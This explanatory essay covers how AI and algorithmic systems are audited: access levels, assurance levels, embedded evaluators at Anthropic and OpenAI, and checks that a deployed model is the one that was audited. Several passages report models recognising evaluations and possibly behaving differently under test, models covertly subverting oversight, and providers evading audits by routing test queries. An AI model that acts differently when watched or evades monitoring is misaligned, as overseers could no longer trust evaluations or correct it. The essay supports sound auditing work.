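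The records left other questions open. After adjusting for age, criminal history and other factors, ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But Northpointe kept its formula secret, and researchers who later reconstructed part of it found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race once they allowed for a more complicated effect of age. The outcome data also recorded arrests, which don't measure crime directly. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that bias distorts both sides' figures.

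ProPublica published its data, so other people could check its work. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year datasets.

### Testing through the front door

Researchers can test a product without patient charts or court records if they can send it their own test cases and already know the right answers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this with three commercial services, from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. A company that sells such a service implies that the service works on its customers' faces, and the researchers tested that claim. They set no pass mark, so this was an evaluation and not a verification.

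The existing test sets were unrepresentative because 80% to 86% of the people in them had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The worst service mislabelled 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no service mislabelled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. About 270 of the people were darker-skinned women, so chance could shift the 34.7% figure by roughly six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap.

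Even in this test, the researchers had to define the right answer. The companies did not say whether their products were meant to identify a person's sex or gender identity, and the researchers assigned labels from names, titles and appearance. Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies tested. This matters less than it would in a confidential audit, because others can follow the paper's instructions to assemble a similar set of photographs and repeat the test.

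The companies received the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press coverage that named them. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

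| Company | Named in 2018 study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Public criticism seems to have worked, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and those products may have been improving too. The researchers also picked these two companies for particular reasons, Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study and Amazon because it was promoting its product to police.

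IBM reported a much lower error rate for its new version, 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test. The follow-up found 17%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the researchers counted every answer. A customer who acts on every answer should expect an error rate closer to 17% for this group.

Outsiders could not tell from error rates alone why the products had failed. Poor lighting in photographs of darker-skinned people was one possible cause, but the products later improved on the same photographs, so any such problem could be overcome. Success at this task is also little evidence of how well the technology works in other uses. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, mostly on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for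 Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

### The risks of testing without permission

The Michigan researchers had a licence and ProPublica had a right to public records. People who test a product through its public interface take more risk, because they may break the company's terms of service and lose their accounts. In the United States, they also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

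Software security has partly solved this problem. Many companies invite outsiders to look for security holes, pay for what they find and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. In October 2024 a workshop of researchers, companies and officials discussed how to extend such arrangements to AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, pointed out that existing protections were written for security testing. He wanted the law to explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful output. A study like *Gender Shades*, which looks for unequal errors, could fall outside a rule that protects only security research.

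Geiger also said that real examples of research abandoned for fear of legal trouble would help make the case. Such examples are hard to collect because there is little record of studies that researchers were too afraid to start.

Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that security testers have settled rules about whom to inform and when, but that his procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. If the flaw is in a model that other companies have built into their products, telling only the developer may leave those companies and their users exposed. Publishing the flaw immediately may help attackers.

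Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a system of "coordinated flaw disclosures", modelled on the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It would include fuller model cards, automated checks of reported flaws and a process for deciding disputed cases. That process is necessary because developers can deny that a result is a flaw, as Northpointe did. But an adjudicator in the COMPAS dispute would also have struggled to decide whether the result was a flaw unless Northpointe's documents had already stated which kind of fairness the product was supposed to meet.

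Safe harbours also help only people who already have something to test. Legal protection would not have let a researcher without hospital records check Epic's model, nor would it have let ProPublica read Northpointe's formula. An auditor can do those checks only if someone grants privileged access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

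## What does an auditor need to see, and what does an audit do?

Suppose the sepsis vendor agrees to an audit. The auditor's job is to reach a conclusion that others can rely on without seeing everything she saw. The vendor's promise to retest its tool after every software update is a good claim to check first.

### One promise, step by step

The auditor and the vendor first agree on the scope, such as every release of the tool last year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system or company and draws a conclusion about the whole. If the scope covers only the standard product, the auditor will learn nothing about a version the vendor adapts for children's hospitals.

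Next, the auditor has to set the criteria, before she looks at any records. "Retest" could mean a full chart review or a five-minute check, so she has to decide which test counts and the deadline for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set such criteria themselves instead of accepting the company's choice.

She then collects evidence. The vendor's folder holds 11 test reports, and its release log lists 11 releases. But a vendor that wanted to hide an untested release could leave it off the log, so she also asks a hospital for its installation records, which list 12. She reruns two of the recorded tests to see whether she gets the same figures. In an interview, an engineer tells her that the twelfth release was an urgent fix and that testing "usually waits" in such cases. This habit, which no document mentions, makes the missing report look less like a one-off mistake.

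The auditor's draft finding is that one of the 12 releases went out untested, and the vendor gets a chance to respond. If the vendor has the missing test report, reliably dated before the release, the auditor has made a factual error and should correct it. If the vendor replies that the fix was harmless, she can record the reply, but the finding stands. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction between correcting facts and influencing conclusions.

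The final report gives the scope, the conclusion, the reasoning and any recommendations, and states how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose that it also list the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid, so that readers know the audit may no longer apply if, for example, the vendor replaces its testing team.

### A prototype and two trial runs

Two auditors could follow these steps and still ask different questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype to standardise the work. They call the process "assurance" and use "audit" only for checking outcomes after a system is in use. Their process is still an audit in the broader sense, because it ends in a graded conclusion based on evidence. They also define "third party" more loosely than standards bodies do, as anyone outside the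 team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company.

The prototype has four parts. The auditor uses a responsibility matrix to work out whom to ask about what. It sets six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished product. An interview protocol supplies the questions, and the auditor also collects data, code, models and documents. The auditor then uses a maturity matrix to grade both the process people followed and the outcome for each topic as "Lagging", "Basic", "Intermediate" or "Industry-Leading". For example, a vendor that studied a hospital's routines carefully but whose alerts still disrupt the wards would score well on process and badly on outcome.

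The last part is a report template with four possible grades for the whole system. The top three range from failing baseline expectations to meeting best practice, and the bottom one is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The bottom grade is a sensible addition because, without it, a company that withholds its records might get a short report with few criticisms.

The matrix is less precise than it looks, and competent auditors could easily disagree about which level a team has reached. One of its topics is whether a system fits the organisation's existing work. On process, a team at either of the top two levels has considered this and won approval for its plan, but a team at the lower of the two has "some room for improvement", for example by asking more people.

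Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They then gave six experts in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

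The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. Leaders had pushed for the document tool, despite little evidence that it was feasible, because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. A designer on one of the projects described "building something that no one was asking for". A future user of the housing tool wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover was a problem in both projects. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and people struggled to recall old decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can do only one assessment should probably do it early.

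Most of the experts found the prototype comprehensive and easy to learn. Three warned that auditors might judge inconsistently, and one thought the prototype less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

This is encouraging evidence for the interviews, but little evidence about the rest of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so the half of the method that grades outcomes remains largely untested. They also didn't speak to anyone in need of housing. The people who designed the prototype ran the pilots, so we can't tell whether an unconnected auditor would have given the same grades. Kim and colleagues present the work as exploratory and say that a real test would require following organisations over years to see whether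 their systems improved.

### What each kind of access makes checkable

Kim and colleagues say the outcome data are missing partly because outsiders rarely get such material unless a law requires it. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend heavily on the material she gets.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read the outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face-labelling services. This is enough to show that a product makes errors, but random tests will probably miss the rare ones.

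Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible answer. White-box access lets the auditor see all of them, including the model's weights. She can then calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail rather than finding them by chance. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to check whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

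*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access allows stronger attacks and a more thorough interpretation of a model. It adds another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. For example, an auditor could learn Epic's definition of sepsis much more easily from a document than from the model's scores.

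Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk small, for instance if auditors work on the developer's premises. They also conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, since a finding of no problems means little otherwise. Auditors with white-box access still need documents and interviews to check claims about a developer's conduct, because a model's weights contain no record of whether the developer kept a promise.

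The timing of access also matters. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

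OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes third-party assessment as an extra layer "alongside our internal work" that guards against self-confirmation. A tester can do this well by giving the company a candid second opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give justified confidence to people who don't trust the company at all, which requires far more access.

### Four levels of assurance

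Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much weight an audit can bear.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
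| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Fewest untested assumptions | As AAL-3, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

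The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a careless developer could get a damning report at AAL-2 while a careful one gets a clean report at AAL-1.

The sepsis audit shows why the top level is hard to reach. The auditor found the twelfth release because a hospital had kept its own list. If the vendor had also installed an untested version at a hospital she never contacted, she would have missed it. To rule out deception, she would need a way to know she had seen every release, and Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody could yet provide equivalent assurance for a frontier AI developer. They recommend research and trial audits to develop the methods.

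### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already used non-public information by then. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model reasons before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose.

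In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised outsiders a more permanent role. Embedded in the company, they would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The company wants evaluators to publish reasoned conclusions based on material it considers too sensitive to publish itself.

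Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

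METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in October's announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

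Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, then asked about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and declined to give the committee the full report. According to White (2026), METR found that improvement on well-specified tasks was likely about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. She conceded in her letter that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

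METR checked the claim against evidence, which is far better than having only Anthropic's word. But a claim is verifiable when different competent people can check it and reach broadly the same conclusion, and only METR can check this one. Because METR found the evidence ambiguous, a second opinion would be especially useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic could do something similar by letting another evaluator see the same material under the same restrictions.

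*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that the arrangement would be no check at all, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is weak here because a bank can't remove its examiners. Still, Gyges goes too far. METR can publish unwelcome findings, and people would notice if Anthropic ended its access after one of them. That gives METR some influence, though much less than a bank examiner has.

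### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

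| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
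| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, and a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

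Apollo's assignment is the closest to a textbook audit because it starts from four claims that could turn out to be false. One is that models have not attempted to subvert oversight during internal use. This is hard to verify because OpenAI's monitoring has gaps and Apollo can search only the records that exist. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it will need when records are missing.

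Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about restrictions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

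OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both organisations can say how redactions affected their conclusions. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one. If the worst behaviour appears in that model, the public report will omit it. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will at least see them.

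METR's work at Anthropic seems to come closest to AAL-2, because its team can look across the company and talk freely to staff. Apollo's and METR's projects at OpenAI appear to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since they use non-public training records but only within an agreed scope. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1. These placements are inferences from the published terms. None of the projects is near AAL-4, because each company still controls what the assessors can access and no assessor could rule out deception.

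### Can staff speak to the assessors?

An engineer told the sepsis auditor that testing "usually waits", which no file recorded. AI safety researchers made the same point about OpenAI's programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing". By her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

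Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

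The confirmation rule is partly reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. The approval rule is harder to defend. An employee can't confidentially report that a manager ignored a warning if the assessor must first tell the company. Employees who want to make such reports are rare, but they may know about the kind of deception that assessors can't otherwise rule out.

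OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason to be cautious. On 9 October, about five weeks before it named the assessors, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

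Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. An employee deciding whether to speak to an assessor doesn't know which is right either, and has to weigh the risk of losing their job. OpenAI's list of approved staff may help the people on it, since they can show they had permission, but everyone else now has a stronger reason to stay quiet. OpenAI could reduce the risk to employees by publishing what any of them may tell an assessor and promising not to punish those who stay within the rules.

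## How can anyone know that the system checked is the system in use?

An auditor's report describes the software as it was when she examined it, but a hospital relying on the report needs to know about the software running on its wards now. Even if the auditor made no mistakes, the two may differ because of an accident, a routine update or fraud.

### Correct findings that mislead

The simplest abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe is examining the wrong product. They point out that frontier AI developers keep many models, including research versions, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The sepsis auditor could make this mistake by testing the copy on the vendor's servers when most hospitals run copies that their own IT staff have connected to local laboratory systems.

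Settings can also change after the audit, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". Suppose a hospital raises the score at which its sepsis tool sends an alert, because the nurses are tired of false alarms. The code stays the same, but the tool now misses patients it would have caught during the audit. A product built on a language model has many more such settings, including the operator's hidden instructions to the model, the filters on its answers, the databases it can search and the rules that decide which of several models handles a request.

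Such changes appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services that run language models for customers, over more than four months. The researchers tracked the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words or parts of words, and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. They had no record of what the providers had done, so they asked some of them about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

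Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. Suppose the hospital's paging system holds back a second alert about the same patient for two hours, to spare the nurses. The sepsis tool and the paging system each pass their own tests, but if another tool has just sent a minor alert about a patient's blood sugar, the sepsis alert arrives two hours late. A language model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software chains together many of its actions. Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk, since good controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

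Brundage and colleagues give another example from security. A company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor approved.

They warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic deep audits of things that change slowly, such as governance, an extra review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of settings. This works only if the monitor can identify which system is running and that system behaves as usual while being monitored.

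### Products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving the controls did much less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratories' measurements were correct but applied only to test conditions. The scandal broke in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

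Recent AI models often recognise tests too. In 96% of runs in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This weakens the inference from test to use, which assumes that a system behaves the same way in both. If a model can tell them apart, good behaviour under test shows only that it can behave well, though a dangerous act under test is still evidence of danger. The 96% figure does not by itself show that the model acted differently because of its suspicions, and a model that always suspected a test would have no reason to behave worse in real use. The inference depends on whether models can tell the difference. In separate work, AISI found that every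 model it tested could reliably distinguish its evaluation scenarios from real deployment data when asked to, and it lists this as a limitation of its own results.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose. A language model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, so an honest developer may have the same problem.

### Comparing answers with the audited model's

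Outsiders can check whether the system in use is the one the auditor examined. This is fairly easy with the sepsis tool. The auditor stores the records of 500 patients and the tool's score for each. If the hospital later runs the same records and any score differs, something has changed. If all 500 scores match, the tool may still have changed in a way that affects only other kinds of patients.

Language models are harder to compare because even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time. Many customers also reach a model through a reseller, which can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Through Google's own interface, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly.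 Through the three resellers they tested, what was supposed to be the same model scored about 37%. Of 24 services they examined, 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

Asking a model for its name is little use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction could often make one company's model claim to be another's. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of a compressed version, which is cheaper to run, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

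Statistical tests do better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service, and the same number from the original model. They then tested whether answers from the two sources differed from each other more than answers from the same source did. In simulations with known alterations, such as compression, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They also applied it, for under $1 each, to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had released.

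*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies a model by its answers to questions about obscure facts. Asked when a little-known bridge opened, one model might answer 1931 every time, while other models give other years. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model gives it consistently. In a comparison of four models, the original model repeated its earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

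The researchers first put the questions to the official service, keep those it answers consistently, and store the answers. They ask again, count how often the official service contradicts its stored answers, and calculate a cautious upper limit on that rate. If it contradicts 20 of 200 answers, for example, the 99% upper limit is about 16%. A suspect service with a true rate of 16% would have a less than 5% chance of disagreeing with 42 or more of the 200 stored answers, so the researchers report a different model if they count at least 42 disagreements.

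Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial services. They paired each with every other service that was cheaper or in the same price range, since those are the swaps a dishonest reseller would make. The test caught all 155 swaps. It raised no false alarms when they compared each service with itself, although by the zero-failure rule 16 clean results are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 30 controls under varied settings also produced no false alarms. If a reseller swaps the model on only some requests, detection requires more evidence. In simulations, a version with two rounds of questions caught 95% of resellers that substituted another model on 15% of requests.

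In a field test, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms as different from the official service. Chance alone would produce one or two false alarms among 28 at the 5% level, so most of the seven probably did differ. This does not prove fraud, because honest providers run the same model with different settings, hidden instructions and degrees of compression. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 because of real differences in compression and low-level software. Whether those differences count as substitutions depends on the contract, so a hospital that cares should specify there whether a compressed copy is still "the same model".

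A test that tolerates honest variation also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to avoid detection. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for such variation. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap at that rate, and it did so only 7% of the time when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The substitute in that experiment was an older release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

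The greatest weakness of all these methods is that a provider may recognise the auditor's questions. It can then send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one, which Cai and colleagues call "benchmark evasion". Fang and colleagues make this harder by writing fresh questions that look like ordinary requests, but acknowledge that the questions offer no protection against a provider that recognises them perfectly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work showing that people can train a weaker model to pass some identity tests.

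A match shows only that the sampled answers resemble the reference model's. The hospital still has to trust whoever supplied the reference, which is often the developer. If the developer changes its model after an audit without announcing it, a reseller's version will change too, and a later comparison between the two will find no difference. The auditor can avoid this problem by storing the model's answers at the time of the audit and using them as the reference.

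### Publishing a fingerprint in advance

A provider that cooperates can offer stronger evidence. One method is a cryptographic commitment, in which the provider publishes a "fingerprint" of a file or number before using it. The fingerprint is a short string that a standard formula produces from the original. Anyone who has the original can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the original from it or find a different original with the same fingerprint.

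*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses lotteries to illustrate the idea. In a London School of Economics blog post, a researcher on the subject explains why publishing a computerised lottery's code is not enough. A reader could see that the program makes a random choice, but the choice may depend on things like the time of day or someone's mouse movements, which nobody can recreate afterwards, so the reader can't confirm that the right person won.

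Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a solution for an airport that picks passengers to search at random. Applied to a lottery with 1,000 entrants and one prize, it works like this:

1. The agency publishes the rule and a final list of entrants, numbered 000 to 999.
2. It picks a secret number, say 482, and publishes the number's fingerprint. (A real secret would have to be much longer, or anyone could find it by trying all the possibilities.)
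3. An outsider rolls three ten-sided dice in public and gets 731.
4. The agency adds the two numbers to get 1,213 and keeps the last three digits, so entrant 213 wins.
5. The agency reveals 482. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, confirm that it matches the one from step 2, and redo the sum.

The agency can't switch to a more convenient number after seeing the dice, because the new number wouldn't match the fingerprint, and the person with the dice can't aim for a particular winner without knowing the agency's number. Entrants therefore don't need to trust either of them completely, but they do have to trust that the two aren't working together. The rules must also cover the case where the agency dislikes the result and claims to have lost its number.

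A successful check proves only that the agency followed its published rule. The draw would still pass the check if that rule excluded everyone whose form arrived on the last day.

An auditor can use commitments in much the same way. When she finishes testing version 4.2 of the sepsis tool, she publishes the fingerprint of its program, its weights and its settings, including the alert threshold. A hospital that runs the tool on its own computers can calculate the fingerprint every night. If someone changes the threshold, the fingerprint changes and the hospital knows that the audit may no longer apply. But the hospital can't tell from the fingerprint whether the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake on a menu also changes it.

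The method is much weaker if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could show the audited files to anyone who asked and run different ones for patients. The hospital needs evidence that the files matching the published fingerprint produced the score it just received.

### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can provide this connection. It convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, either swaps the balls or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20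 correct answers, he has good reason to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Proofs about AI models apply the same idea to arithmetic. The vendor proves that a model with the published fingerprint, given this patient's data, produces this score. The hospital never sees the model's weights and doesn't have to repeat the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that produces a separate proof for each layer of a language model, so that many computers can work on the proofs at once. The checker confirms that the fingerprint of the weights matches the one announced for the model.

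The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, one machine would need more than two hours to prove one run for each of 20 hospital patients. A sepsis tool is probably far smaller and faster to prove, but the most capable language models are much larger than Llama-2-7B.

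The same paper proposes a lighter protocol whose evidence takes about 12 milliseconds to check. It saves time by giving the checker the values along a path through the model instead of a proof of the whole calculation. The evidence is about 19 times larger than zkLLM's proof, and it includes some of the model's weights, which a vendor may want to keep secret.

With a full zero-knowledge proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust the vendor's staff or computers, but it still has to trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the auditor who said which model the fingerprint belongs to. It also has to check that the proof used the right patient's data, because a correct calculation on another patient's blood test would be useless.

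Developers could also use these proofs for test results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof whose public part includes the model's fingerprint, the test data and a claimed figure. An outsider could then confirm the figure without seeing the model, which would have helped fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's system card. However, a proven figure can still be misleading, since the vendor of a program that never raises an alarm could prove its 90% accuracy in the same way.

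### Evidence from the chip

Hardware attestation takes much less computation because it relies on a specially built chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip takes a fingerprint of the software when it starts and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the auditor's, and sends patient data only if they match. The chip also encrypts the program's memory while it runs, so the company operating the server can't read or alter it. Recent systems extend this protection to the graphics processors that do most of the computation for AI models, and to the connections between them.

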